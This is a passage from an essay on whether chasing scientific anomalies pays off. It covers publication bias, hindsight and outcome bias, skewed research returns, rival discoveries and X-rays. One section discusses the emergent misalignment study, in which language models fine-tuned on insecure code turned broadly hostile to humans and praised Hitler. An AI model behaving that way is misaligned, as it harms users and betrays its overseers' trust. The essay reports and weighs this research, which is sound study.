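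The short chases are also the easiest place to save time. If the laboratory could finish each first look in two days, the total would fall by 64 weeks, from 152 to 88. Knowing in advance which five of the six promising anomalies would fail would save 60 weeks. So the yield from chasing anomalies may depend as much on how quickly a field can check them as on how well its researchers choose which ones to chase.

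### Social science experiments with a complete list

Researchers can sometimes get the full list of attempts. In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits used the archive of TESS, a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation that runs survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. Social scientists compete to have their studies run, so every study in the archive had passed peer review, and the programme requires samples large enough to detect an effect.

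The archive held 249 studies from 2002 to 2012. Franco and colleagues left out seven that had appeared in book chapters and 21 whose results or fate they couldn't determine. For the remaining 221, they searched for papers and emailed the researchers when they found none. About 41% of the studies had strong results, meaning the tests supported most or all of the hypotheses. Another 37% had mixed results, and 22% had null results, meaning most or all of the hypotheses failed.

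Roughly 60% of the studies with strong results were published, compared with 20% of those with null results. This gap arose mainly before studies reached journals, because researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results. Among the studies they did write up, the strength of the result was not significantly related to whether they were published.

Setting the mixed results aside, 65% of the studies had strong results. By the visibility formula, with s at 60% and f at 20%, strong results should make up about 85% of the published studies. Even in a programme that screened every proposal, a reader of the journals would think social scientists' hypotheses hold up much more often than they do.

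The reasons researchers gave for not writing up null results would apply just as well to anomalies. Franco and colleagues had detailed replies from 26 of these researchers. Fifteen had abandoned the project because they thought a null result had no chance of publication, even if they found it interesting. Nine had given priority to other work. Two had published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller samples of people who were easier to recruit. Readers of those two papers would see the positive result but not the null result from the better experiment.

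A null result in a planned experiment is different from a failed chase, so the 20% can't simply be used as f, but it does make a very low f more believable. The social scientists had won a competitive grant and had proper data, so they had good reason to publish, yet most of them didn't publish their null results. A researcher whose chase has failed usually has less reason to publish. Franco and colleagues could also find the unpublished studies because TESS had listed them all. In alignment, the entries to the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse, form a comparable list, but ordinary chases aren't listed anywhere.

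### The 750 GeV excess

Particle physics has a famous, publicly documented example of a failed chase. In December 2015, physicists at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva had more pairs of photons than expected with a combined mass of about 750 GeV, six times the mass of the Higgs boson. A new particle could have produced them. *What Makes A Discovery* (2023) puts the excess at 3.9 standard deviations at one detector, ATLAS, and 3.4 at another, CMS. Without a new particle, the chance of an excess that large at that mass was about 1 in 20,000 for ATLAS and 1 in 3,300 for CMS.

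Theorists responded at once. In slides for a talk, Strumia (2016) kept a running count of papers under the heading "The Gold Rush": 10 on 16 December, 101 on Christmas Day and 263 by 1 March. That April, Yirka (2016) reported in *Diphoton bump at LHC leads to generation of hundreds of theoretical papers* that there were so many papers that journal editors had to pick which ones to publish. The excess was a statistical fluctuation and faded as the two detectors collected more data.

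This could have happened without anyone making a mistake, and *What Makes A Discovery* finds no reason to suspect a measurement error of any consequence. Physicists have carried out many thousands of searches at the collider, so chance alone will produce some results that look extremely unlikely. If each search has a five-in-a-million chance of producing an excess as striking as this one, 10,000 searches have about a 5% chance of producing at least one. Physicists can correct for this when they know how many searches there have been. A biologist or a machine-learning researcher who finds an odd result usually can't, because nobody has counted the places where something odd could have appeared.

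The episode also shows that one anomaly can lead to many chases. Every team that set aside other work to explain the excess began a chase of its own. If each of the 263 papers took one physicist four weeks (an invented figure), the theorists had spent about twenty years of working time by the beginning of March. Counting the excess as a single failure leaves out nearly all of that work.

The theorists may still have been right to try. Strumia's slides describe the excess as "maybe the main discovery in 30 years" and maybe the main statistical fluctuation. According to *What Makes A Discovery*, even the most enthusiastic supporters of the excess gave it about a 50% chance of being real, but a discovery that important can be worth pursuing at much lower odds.

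Outsiders can count this failure because the anomaly had a name and a public announcement, a database tracked the papers that cited it, and the same experiments later published data in which it disappeared. But this example is still selected for its fame. An excess that attracted two papers before it faded would be just as much a failure, and few people outside the field would hear of it.

### Neglected anomalies found by looking back

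Historians can sometimes identify an anomaly that researchers saw and didn't pursue. These cases have a selection problem of their own, even though they seem to fill the gap in the record. Double descent, in machine learning, is an example. As a model gets larger, its error on new data may fall, then rise to a peak at about the size where the model is just large enough to fit all its training data, and then fall again. The second fall contradicts the textbook expectation that a model with too many parameters does badly on new data. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues gave the pattern its name in a 2019 paper that made it widely known.

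The following year, Marco Loog and colleagues replied to Belkin's paper with a letter called *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, which pointed to earlier descriptions of the same behaviour going back to 1989. They wrote that the pattern had not been overlooked, since some researchers had known about it and studied it. The same history could also be read as the field failing to chase a major anomaly for thirty years. On either reading, the early results were labelled a "prehistory" only after Belkin's result had become celebrated.

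In the visibility formula, let p now be the share of neglected anomalies that were worth chasing, s the chance that someone later rediscovers one that was worth chasing, and f the chance that someone rediscovers one that wasn't. Hardly anybody searches thirty-year-old papers for anomalies that still mean nothing, so f is close to zero. The formula then gives a visible rate close to 100%, whatever the value of p. Nearly every neglected anomaly we know about will look like a missed opportunity, even if 999 in 1,000 were not worth chasing.

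We know about Mendel's forgotten work on heredity, which Loeb uses to argue that scientists overlook too much, because scientists later recognized its value. Such cases prove that researchers sometimes overlook something valuable, but a longer list of them would be little help in estimating how often this happens. That estimate requires a record that also includes the worthless anomalies. An anomaly register would be one such record. It is a dated log that researchers fill in before they know what any entry is worth.

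## Undoing hindsight: how surprising and how promising was it at the time?

Without an anomaly register, anyone who wants to know how promising a famous anomaly first looked has to ask people who know how it turned out. Psychologists have found in tests that people can't simply set such knowledge aside when they make judgments.

### What knowing the outcome does

In his classic experiments on hindsight bias, reported in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people short accounts of events they knew little about, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each account came with four possible endings. Fischhoff did not tell one group which ending had happened, and he told each of four other groups that a different ending was the true one. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the account.

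People who didn't know the ending gave a British victory about a 34% chance, while those who believed the British had won gave it about 57%. Believing the Gurkhas had won raised the estimated chance of that outcome from about 21% to 38%. False endings produced the bias too, so people weren't just spotting real clues that others had missed. The ending people believed also changed which facts in the account they thought mattered.

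Fischhoff then asked people who knew the ending to answer as if they didn't, or to estimate how others who didn't know it had answered. They overestimated how much they would have known and how much the others did know. A scientist who honestly tries to recall how an anomaly looked before it was explained is likely to make the same mistake. An interviewer can't correct the scientist's answer by subtracting a standard amount, because knowing the ending shifted people's answers by 23 percentage points for a British victory and 17 for a Gurkha one.

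Paul Slovic and Fischhoff applied the idea to research findings in *On the Psychology of Experimental Surprises* (1977). In one of their examples, researchers inject a virgin rat with blood from a rat that has just given birth, to see whether she will mother the pups. Some participants learned what the first rat did, while others only considered each possible result. Those who knew the first result thought it more likely that further rats would behave the same way. The gap shrank but did not disappear when Slovic and Fischhoff asked people to explain how the opposite result could have happened, so a reviewer of an old anomaly might try the same exercise.

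*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If judgments follow a bell curve, the average person who knows an outcome rates it as more foreseeable than do about 65% of people who don't know it. That is a moderate bias, and many people with hindsight still judge reasonably well. The bias may be larger when scientists describe their own discoveries, because they have told these stories many times and, unlike Fischhoff's participants judging the Gurkha war, have a stake in them.

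### Good decisions and good luck

A reviewer who recovers the original odds can still go wrong by grading the decision on its result, an error called outcome bias. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), using five studies of medical decisions and gambles. In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of the patients who have it. Some participants read that the patient recovered and others that he died.

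The participants knew everything relevant that the physician knew, including the 8%, but they rated his thinking as better when the patient lived. This differs from hindsight bias because the participants didn't have to guess the odds. When Baron and Hershey asked, people said that outcomes shouldn't affect such ratings, but their ratings showed the effect anyway.

Suppose two researchers get the same strange reading from the same kind of instrument. Each has a one-in-twenty chance of finding something new, and each spends two weeks looking. One finds a loose cable and the other finds a new effect. They made equally good decisions, but a department is likely to praise only the second for her judgment, and her students may conclude that they should chase more anomalies.

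In the gambles, participants also rated a choice more highly when the rejected option turned out badly. The decision to chase an anomaly may get the same undeserved credit if the planned project it displaced later fails, even though nobody could have known it would when the chase began.

Outcomes are still useful evidence. If one researcher succeeds in eight of forty chases and her colleagues average two of forty, that is some evidence that she chooses well. But if a reviewer already knows everything the researcher knew when she made a decision, it is a mistake to grade that decision differently because of its single result.

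### Anomalies recognised only afterwards

Hindsight also affects which facts are listed as anomalies, through what Lightman and Gingerich call retrorecognition. They support the idea with five cases from astronomy, geology, biology and physics.

One of Lightman and Gingerich's cases, the flatness problem, concerns the expansion of the universe. Gravity slows the expansion, and Ω, the ratio of the universe's gravitational energy to its energy of motion, determines whether the expansion will ever reverse. In the Big Bang model, any departure of Ω from 1 grows with time. When Lightman and Gingerich wrote in 1992, cosmologists felt certain that Ω lay between 0.1 and 10. To be that close to 1 after about 10 billion years, Ω must have started within roughly one part in 10⁵⁹ of 1, and the model did not explain why.

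Robert Dicke raised the flatness problem in 1969, but for years few cosmologists considered it serious. Some thought the universe had simply started that way. Margaret Geller objected that it makes no sense to call the universe's starting conditions improbable when there is only one universe. In 1981 Alan Guth proposed inflation, a brief burst of extremely rapid expansion that would have driven Ω very close to 1 whatever its initial value. Even then, he used an appendix of his paper to argue that the problem was real. Many cosmologists came to agree with him, including Charles Misner, who said he hadn't thought the problem serious until inflation offered an explanation.

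The second case is the fit between the coasts of South America and Africa, which anyone with a map of the Atlantic could have noticed by the early 17th century. Around 1800 Alexander von Humboldt proposed that the lands on either side had once been joined. Antonio Snider-Pellegrini argued the same half a century later, and Osmond Fisher suggested a mechanism in 1881, but most scientists ignored or dismissed all three. Alfred Wegener made a much more careful case in 1912, using geological and fossil evidence. Most geologists still regarded the fit as a curiosity, and his theory of continental drift remained controversial until the 1960s, when magnetic patterns in the ocean floor supported the theory and plate tectonics explained how continents could move sideways.

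Lightman and Gingerich suggest several reasons for the pattern. Some anomalies are hard to recognise within the old theory, and scientists tend to ignore problems they have no idea how to solve. Science is also conservative, which has the advantage that researchers work out each theory in enough detail to organise many facts.

A list of important anomalies compiled today will therefore mix several kinds of case. A hypothetical list might contain 20 anomalies that major theories later explained. In five cases, nobody at the time saw anything odd. In another seven, people noticed the oddity, but other work led to the explanation, as happened with Mercury's orbit. In the remaining eight, researchers chased the anomaly and found the answer. Counting all 20 as successes for chasing anomalies would include 12 cases in which chasing did not produce the result. The list also omits every anomaly that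 no theory made important.

Retrorecognition is easier to establish for a whole field than for every person in it. Dicke saw the flatness problem 12 years before inflation, and Wegener saw the fit of the continents as a clear anomaly half a century before most geologists did. Other scientists could have pursued both at the time. Lightman and Gingerich's definition includes anomalies that a small part of the community noted but most scientists did not consider important. A fact that one person found odd and others dismissed can therefore be a missed research opportunity.

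Lightman and Gingerich chose their five cases to illustrate retrorecognition, so the cases show that it happens but not how often. They say such anomalies are hard to document, since by definition many go unnoticed at first. They call the flatness problem perhaps their most complicated example, because not all cosmologists accepted inflation or the problem it solved. They also describe a continuum of anomalies, with retrorecognised ones at one end. At the other end are cases like Ernest Rutherford's discovery that particles fired at atoms sometimes bounce backwards, which physicists soon recognised as a serious problem for the existing model of the atom.

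Most laboratory anomalies are probably closer to Rutherford's case, because the researcher has made a specific prediction and can see that it failed. By contrast, all five of Lightman and Gingerich's cases concern broad theories of nature, where a fact can be so familiar that it no longer seems to need explaining.

The cases also don't show that noticing sooner would have helped. Isaac Newton was puzzled that the mass that resists a push always equals the mass that gravity acts on. He timed pendulums filled with gold, salt, wheat and other materials and confirmed that the two were equal, but he did not find out why. No one explained it until Einstein developed general relativity more than two centuries later.

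### The survey before the emergent misalignment paper

To avoid hindsight bias, researchers can ask people what they expect before they learn the result. The team that discovered emergent misalignment did this with a survey before releasing its paper. Researchers judged how surprising each item on a long list of possible experimental results would be. The list mixed the team's actual results with other plausible experiments and results. Owain Evans, a co-author of the paper, reported that the researchers found the actual results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. *On Emergent Misalignment*, a commentary on the paper, reproduces his posts about the survey.

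This design is good because respondents who don't know which results are real can't adjust their expectations to fit them. It also avoids asking people directly whether a finding surprises them, a question that invites them to agree with the person who found it.

The survey is hard to weigh, however, because Evans's descriptions don't include the number of respondents, the wording of the questions or how the team chose whom to ask. The post announcing the paper doesn't mention the survey. The supplementary information for the Nature version has no survey data either, although Betley and colleagues write there that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had predicted this type of behaviour. Evans called the survey "a little survey" in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*.

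The ratings of the other items on the list are just as important. Suppose respondents scored the real results at 4.5 out of 5 for surprise. If they scored the alternatives at 2, they expected fine-tuning on insecure code to do something else. If they scored the alternatives at 4.4, almost anything on the list would have surprised them about as much as the real results did.

Later descriptions have made the survey sound more rigorous than Evans did. Soligo and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), call it pre-registered, which would mean the team filed its plan before collecting answers. Evans says only that the survey came before the paper's release. The term may have come from another part of the project. In the peer review file for *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, "preregistered" refers to 48 extra questions the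 team asked its models to check that the effect was not limited to the eight main ones.

The survey can't have come before the experiments either, because its list included their results. This is not a serious flaw, since the respondents still did not know what the team had found. But the people who chose the alternatives knew the real results and could have unintentionally made them stand out. Writing the list before running the experiments would have removed that risk, but the team could hardly have listed a result it had not yet thought of.

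The survey is therefore reasonable evidence that the finding surprised a group of researchers, but poor evidence of how much or how widely it surprised them. Some people also expressed surprise after the release. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk for decades, said he wouldn't have predicted the outcome. One of Nature's referees called the jump from insecure code to hatred of humans "very surprising". Hindsight bias normally makes people less willing to admit surprise, so these admissions are more believable.

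### Claims to have expected it

Other people said they had expected the paper's result. One told Evans that a model deliberately trained to undermine human interests in one area would fairly obviously do so in others. *On Emergent Misalignment* argues that most of these people were misdescribing their earlier views. Fischhoff's experiments make that plausible, but they can't show which individuals were mistaken.

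In the first report, a second Nature referee called the observation original and described it as "an unexpected generalisation effect". In the second report, the same referee argued that it wasn't surprising, because Arditi and colleagues had already shown in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that one direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses requests. The team replied that refusing harmful requests differs from giving harmful answers to harmless ones, and that models trained to stop refusing had behaved quite differently in its tests.

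The change between the two reports looks like hindsight bias, since follow-up papers had made the effect more familiar by then. But the referee had already asked about the work on refusal in the first report, so they may have had that explanation in mind from the start and pressed it harder after finding the team's first reply unconvincing. Either way, being able to explain the result afterwards doesn't mean the referee could have predicted it.

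Evans proposed a useful test, which is whether a theory accounts for most of the paper's many findings. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues report that the misalignment disappeared from their main tests when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. They also found some misalignment in a model trained only on sequences of numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Someone who expected the headline result for the right reasons should have expected at least some of these other findings too.

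In a later online discussion, one commenter made a more careful claim. He wrote that he had always expected training to generalise in strange ways that nobody could control, and that emergent misalignment was the kind of thing he would have predicted five years earlier. He did not claim to have foreseen this particular form. When another participant replied that the models' cartoonish villainy was real news, the first commenter answered that people should draw the broader lesson that we can't predict how systems will misgeneralise.

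His claim and the survey can both be right. Suppose he would have given a 50% chance that narrow fine-tuning has some strange, broad effect, split evenly among 50 possible effects, or 1% each. Suppose a more typical researcher would have given the 50 effects a combined chance of only 5%, or 0.1% each. If one of them then turns up, the evidence favours the commenter's view by ten to one. But he had given that particular effect only a 1% chance, so it should have surprised him too.

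The commenter deserves credit for the general view if he held it at the time. Researchers had discussed unintended goals arising in training for years before 2025, so he could have held it before the result. But "I would have predicted this" is the kind of statement that Fischhoff's participants got wrong, and only something he wrote before the result could show how confident he was. His view is also little help in choosing which anomaly to chase, because a researcher who expects strange behaviour everywhere still needs to know which strange behaviour is worth a month of work.

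Later explanations may make the result look even more natural. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) examines how similar different kinds of data are in a model's internal representations, and whether the broad effect is unexpected given the model before fine-tuning. If that approach works, researchers may be able to predict similar effects in future. But that ability would come partly from investigating the original anomaly, so it would not show that anyone could have predicted the original result beforehand.

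### Making forecasts routine

In *Predict Science to Improve Science* (2019), the economists Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt propose that researchers routinely collect forecasts of a study's results before anyone knows them. Readers could then compare the findings with what experts expected at the time, rather than with what those experts remember expecting. Forecasts could also help with unpublished null results, because a study that finds no effect is clearly informative if most experts had predicted a large one.

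Forecasts from a single expert may be a poor guide to what a field expected. For *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), DellaVigna and Pope asked 208 academic experts to forecast how 15 incentives and other treatments would affect people's effort on a simple task. The average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual ones. Experts with more citations or higher academic rank were no more accurate than the rest. So a famous scientist's statement that a result did or didn't surprise her is weak evidence of how predictable it was.

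In *Advancing science by designing for surprise*, James Evans, Petroff and King (2026) want to measure what whole fields expect. They point out that language models trained on a field's literature already approximate what its members expect, and suggest checking those approximations against scientists' survey answers and citation behaviour. They also object to writing up surprising results as expected ones, because this hides the anomaly from readers.

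Their approach could help reconstruct how past anomalies looked, but only if the language model has seen nothing written after the discovery. A model trained on papers about plate tectonics has the same hindsight as a geologist who learned the theory at school. Even with a strict cut-off date, the model would learn little about private doubts and hunches from the published literature.

Evans and colleagues also report that papers with the most surprising combinations of content and fields are roughly five times more likely to be massive hits, judged by citations. This figure doesn't measure the return on chasing surprises, because the analysis covers only finished papers and leaves out surprising leads that came to nothing. An unusual combination of fields in a paper is also different from an unexpected reading in a laboratory. Surprise depends on the audience too, and Evans and colleagues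 advise scientists to look for the readers whose expectations a finding most upsets. Anyone who calls a result surprising should therefore always state who was surprised.

Forecasting works best for planned studies, because someone has to write the question before the result arrives. With an anomaly, usually nobody has thought to ask the question beforehand, but researchers can still make a forecast after they notice the anomaly and before they know its cause.

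### Surprising is not the same as promising

A result is surprising if people thought it unlikely. It is promising if investigating it is likely to produce something worth more than the time it takes. A thermometer reading of 400 degrees in a cold room is very surprising but not promising, because the best response is usually to replace the thermometer. In the molecular biology laboratories Dunbar studied, more than half of all results went against the scientists' predictions, so the scientists could not have used surprise alone to decide which results to pursue.

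Greater surprise can even make an anomaly less likely to be real. Suppose an odd result has two possible causes, a genuine new effect with prior probability e and a mundane fault with prior probability b, and that either would certainly produce it. Ignoring the small chance that both are present, the probability that the effect is real is

P(real) = e / (e + b)

If faults occur in one experiment in 20 and the effect had a prior probability of one in 100, the effect has about a 17% chance of being real. If the prior probability was one in 1,000, the chance falls to about 2%. The scientists Dunbar observed were following the same logic when they first suspected their methods.

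The less likely effect may still be the better one to chase. Suppose it would be worth 50 times as much if real, because it would overturn more of what the field believes. Its expected value is then 2% of 50, or 1, compared with 0.17 for the other, so two weeks spent checking it are worth about six times as much. A surprise rating can't distinguish these cases, because it includes no estimate of how common faults are, what a real effect would be worth or how long the check would take.

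To test a decision to chase an anomaly, a reviewer needs a forecast of the chase's value made at the time. The forecast might include the researcher's estimate of the chance that the anomaly will survive a first check, what she thinks it would be worth if it did, and how many weeks she is willing to spend on it. A reviewer can learn little from one forecast, because a chase with a 5% chance of success usually fails even when the estimate is right. But given a hundred chases that researchers had rated at 5%, a reviewer could check whether about five succeeded.

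In the emergent misalignment survey, as Evans describes it, respondents judged how surprising the finished results would be. The team had decided to investigate earlier, when all it had was a model that rated its own alignment as low, and the survey didn't measure how promising that first oddity looked. Someone could think the oddity deserved a quick test without predicting that Hitler would appear in the results. Equally, the respondents' surprise doesn't show that the test was a wise use of time. A message the team wrote the week it decided to investigate, stating what it hoped to learn and how long it planned to spend, would be better evidence than any number of surprise ratings.

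## Valuing the results: rare large successes, shared costs and what others would have found

A laboratory might count every failed chase, recover its original forecasts and conclude that 99 chases in 100 fail. Chasing anomalies could still be the best use of its time, because one very large success can outweigh many failures. This is the best reply to the complaint about survivorship bias, and simple arithmetic shows why it works and why it is hard to test.

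### Rare successes in small samples

In an invented example, chasing an anomaly costs the same as a planned project. One chase in 100 succeeds, and each success is worth 300 units. One planned project in five succeeds, and each success is worth 10. The average chase is then worth 3 units and the average project 2, so chasing returns 50% more for the same cost, even though it fails more often.

A list of famous chases would greatly overstate that yield, since every chase on it is worth 300, a hundred times the average. But a complete record can also understate it. The chance that n chases include no success is 0.99ⁿ, or about 67% for 40 chases. About two in three laboratories with complete records of 40 chases would therefore find a yield of zero. Forty planned projects would produce about eight successes, so these laboratories would wrongly conclude that planning was better.

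The other third wouldn't get the true average of 3 either, because one success in 40 chases gives an average of 7.5 and two give 15.

A 95% chance of at least one success requires 299 chases. Even that many may be too few for a comparison with planned work, because there is about a 20% chance that at most one succeeds. The average chase would then appear to be worth 1 or less, compared with 2 for a project.

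People can also use the same arithmetic to defend a bad practice. If only one chase in 200 succeeded, the average chase would be worth 1.5 and planning would be the better choice. A run of 40 failures has an 82% chance at that success rate and a 67% chance at the higher rate, so it is weak evidence about which rate is correct. Someone who still defends chasing anomalies after 40 failures may be right, but needs other evidence that successes are large enough and common enough.

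The argument also suits a funder better than a single researcher. Someone who chases one anomaly a year for 40 years has a 67% chance of never succeeding. A field with 100 such people chases 4,000 anomalies and can expect about 40 successes. A funder can therefore reasonably want researchers to chase more anomalies than a young scientist would if she needs a result to get her next job.

### How unequal the value of research is

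The reply depends on a few results being worth far more than the rest, and there is good evidence that they are. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, found that the top 10% of innovations in their samples captured between 48% and 93% of the total returns. They conclude that policymakers should not judge a technology programme negatively for having many economic failures, and should look mainly at its few big successes.

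Citations to scientific papers are similarly unequal. A handful of papers collect thousands of citations while the vast majority collect a few or none, according to an essay by Aaron Clauset, Daniel Larremore and Roberta Sinatra that Collins reports on in *Science Funding Prioritizes Past Success—and That’s a Problem*. Even star scientists owe their reputations to one or a few discoveries, as Einstein does to relativity, according to *The Science of Career*.

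Inequality on this scale makes the sampling problem worse. The example above gave every successful chase the same value. Suppose instead that nine successes in ten are worth 100 and the tenth is worth 2,100. The average success is still worth 300 and the average chase still worth 3, but 70% of the value now comes from one chase in 1,000. There is a 74% chance that a record of 299 chases will include no success of that size, and without one the average chase is worth only about 0.9. Scherer and Harhoff similarly warn that in real portfolios, even a large number of projects leaves substantial uncertainty about the total return.

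However, all this evidence concerns research and innovation in general, so it doesn't show that the most valuable results came from chasing anomalies. If one planned project in 200 also produced a result worth 300, the average planned project would be worth 3.5 instead of 2, more than the average chased anomaly. A small sample of planned projects would probably miss those large successes too.

*Inequality of innovation* used surveys of firms in the Netherlands and found that returns were more concentrated for more novel innovations. This gives some indirect support for treating the two practices differently. If chases tend to produce more novel results than plans do, their value may also be more concentrated. But a firm's income from a new product is a poor measure of the value of a scientific discovery, and more concentrated returns need not be higher on average.

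Because nobody can reliably predict which proposals will succeed, Clauset and his colleagues suggest that funders reject those that fail basic requirements and choose among the rest at random. This argues for funding a wide variety of work, including some that chases anomalies.

### What rivals would have found

A person who makes even a very large discovery may have contributed little if someone else was about to make it too. The sociologist Robert Merton called independent discoveries of the same thing "multiples". In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) says that the history of science includes thousands of them. They suggest that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators turn to the problem.

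Merton was careful about that conclusion. Historians usually know who made a discovery, but not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. Without that number, nobody can say how many people a field needs before a solution becomes likely. A list of multiples also leaves out discoveries that only one person made, so it can't show how common multiples are.

Better estimates come from attempts to count rivals across a whole field. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) does this for structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require them to deposit each structure in a public database, which keeps it hidden until release, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein could therefore see when two teams had finished the same structure without knowing about each other.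 Of 67,297 projects between 1999 and 2017, 3,279 (5%) were in such a race. Structural biologists thought they had a 27% chance of losing out to a rival between submission and publication, but the actual figure was 3%.

In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy reviews several other counts. In 1966, 1.2% of surveyed scientists said that someone had already beaten them to the result of their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the risk of being scooped over a whole project was about 2.5%. Patent disputes over who invented something first were far rarer, with 1,329 decisions compared with some 6.3 million successful applications.

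Clancy uses these figures to estimate how long a discovery would be delayed if the first discoverer gave up. If someone else has a 2–3% chance of publishing the idea each year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody does so within 20 years.

The estimate depends heavily on the period that the percentage covers. A rival in Hill and Stein's data has only the few months before release to publish first. If the 3% chance applied to every four months rather than every year, there would be only a 16% chance that nobody else published within 20 years. This correction may go too far, because it assumes every protein has the same number of rivals. Clancy reports that the most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group, so a typical structure probably had fewer rivals than the average suggests.

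In the model in *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025), the projects with the highest scientific potential attract the most competitors. In Clancy's illustration, such a project has a 10% chance of rediscovery each year, so there is only a 12% chance that nobody makes the discovery in 20 years. Clancy thinks the discoveries most at risk of being lost for decades are those that prove important later but don't look important beforehand.

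An odd result that looks like a fault attracts few rivals, so the one person who investigates it may bring a discovery forward by many years. This is a good argument for chasing anomalies, but it is much weaker when everyone finds the anomaly exciting. Hundreds of theorists wrote papers on the 750 GeV excess, and if it had been a real particle, most of them would have added little that a competitor wasn't about to publish.

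A research community can go a long time without finding something, as happened during the Cold War. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. When contact with Soviet mathematicians became easier, he learned that they had done a great deal of work on such problems. Clancy, who retells the story, also cites evidence that the easier contact had no clear large effect on the overall quality of mathematics. Perhaps the most important ideas had already spread between the two sides, or both had found them.

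If rivals would have made a discovery six months later, making it first is worth only six months of its benefit. Suppose the successful chase worth 300 provides a benefit of 10 a year for 30 years. If a rival would have made the discovery one year later, the chase added only 10, and the average chase was worth 0.1 instead of 3.

Planned work needs the same correction. If its successes also yield their value evenly over 30 years, and each comes three years before a rival's would have, a success worth 10 adds 1, and the average planned project is worth 0.2. Chasing then looks half as good as planning. But if chases bring their discoveries forward by ten years, the average chase is worth 1, five times as much as the average planned project. The two are equal when chases bring discoveries forward by two years. These calculations leave out any later discoveries that also come sooner as a result,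 which could make even a short lead valuable.

Prizes and citations don't measure this kind of value. Hill and Stein found that the losing paper in a race receives 44% of the two papers' combined citations. The winner gets the larger share for being first, even though science may have gained only a few months from it. The second paper is also useful because, as Merton points out, independent discoveries help confirm a result and make other scientists more likely to notice it.

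### Who else could have discovered X-rays

X-rays are a useful test, because other people had seen their effects before Röntgen and done little about them. In *Röntgen’s Mysterious X Rays*, Baigrie (2002) describes how William Crookes, who designed the kind of vacuum tube Röntgen used, often found that photographic plates lying near his tubes had fogged. He returned some to the manufacturer and complained about their quality. Other scientists saw fluorescent materials glow near such tubes but did not trace the cause.

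In Philadelphia, the physicist Arthur Goodspeed and the photographer William Jennings even made an X-ray picture, on 22 February 1890. After they had been photographing electrical discharges, Goodspeed showed Jennings some Crookes tubes while two coins lay on a photographic plate nearby. When Jennings developed the plates, he found two discs that nobody could explain. The plate was "thrown aside and forgotten", according to an early account in Scientific American.

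*X-ray plates from 1896 give a snapshot of Penn’s place in history* (Sashin, 2025) reports that Goodspeed remembered the discs only after Röntgen published. He repeated Röntgen's experiments in January 1896 and wrote that he and Jennings claimed no credit for the accident.

These near misses support two opposite conclusions. One is that somebody else might soon have investigated the effect, if several people had already produced it. Philipp Lenard was also close to discovering X-rays. *The Röntgen Ray*, an early lecture on the discovery, describes how he fitted a small aluminium window to his tube to let cathode rays into the open air, where he could study them more easily. A physicist examining what came out of a tube had a good chance of coming across X-rays.

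But nearly six years passed between the Philadelphia plate and Röntgen's report of 28 December 1895. In that time nobody successfully followed up the discs, the fogged plates or the glowing materials, so it was evidently much easier to produce the effect than to recognise that it needed explaining.

Baigrie says that virtually all the principal laboratories in Europe began working on X-rays and that more than 100 papers on them appeared within a year. The rush shows how many people could do the work once they knew there was something to find, but not how many would have started without Röntgen. The near misses came to be seen as clues only because he had explained them. A fogged plate often has a more ordinary cause, and Crookes's complaint may have been a sensible response to what he knew.

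The evidence doesn't settle whether a rival would have discovered X-rays within months or only after several more years. Before the end of the century, doctors were using X-rays to examine the skull, heart and lungs. If Röntgen's work brought the discovery forward by two years, its medical value was two extra years of X-ray diagnosis, minus the harm from the severe burns that early users also caused. That could still be an excellent return on six weeks of work (Baigrie's figure; Kuhn says seven), but it is much less than the value of all radiography since.

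### Sharing costs with the planned project

Röntgen already had the tube and fluorescent screen in his laboratory when he noticed the glow. A researcher who meets an anomaly during a planned project can usually investigate it with that project's equipment, data and staff, so anyone judging whether the investigation was worthwhile has to decide how much of their cost to attribute to it.

Suppose a laboratory spends 240 researcher-weeks: 60 on building equipment, 140 on planned experiments, and 40 on chasing 20 anomalies for two weeks each. The planned experiments produce results worth 140. Nineteen of the anomalies yield nothing, and one leads to a discovery worth 80 after subtracting the value of what rivals would have found.

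| How to divide the credit and cost | Chases: value and weeks | Value per week | Planned work: value and weeks | Value per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the chase, including the cost of the equipment | 80 from 100 weeks | 0.8 | 140 from 140 weeks | 1.0 |
| All to the agenda, leaving chases with only their own time | 0 from 40 weeks | 0 | 220 from 200 weeks | 1.1 |
| Marginal cost only | 80 from 40 weeks | 2.0 | 40 from 40 further weeks | 1.0 |

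Although the laboratory did the same work in all three cases, the first method makes planned work look slightly better, the second makes chasing look like a complete waste, and the third makes chasing look twice as good.

The marginal method is the right one for a laboratory that already has the equipment. The 60 weeks are spent whether or not anyone chases an anomaly, so the choice is how to use the other 40. If the laboratory had used them for more planned experiments, and these had gone as well as the earlier ones, they would have produced results worth 40 and brought its total to 180, compared with the 220 it reached with the chases.

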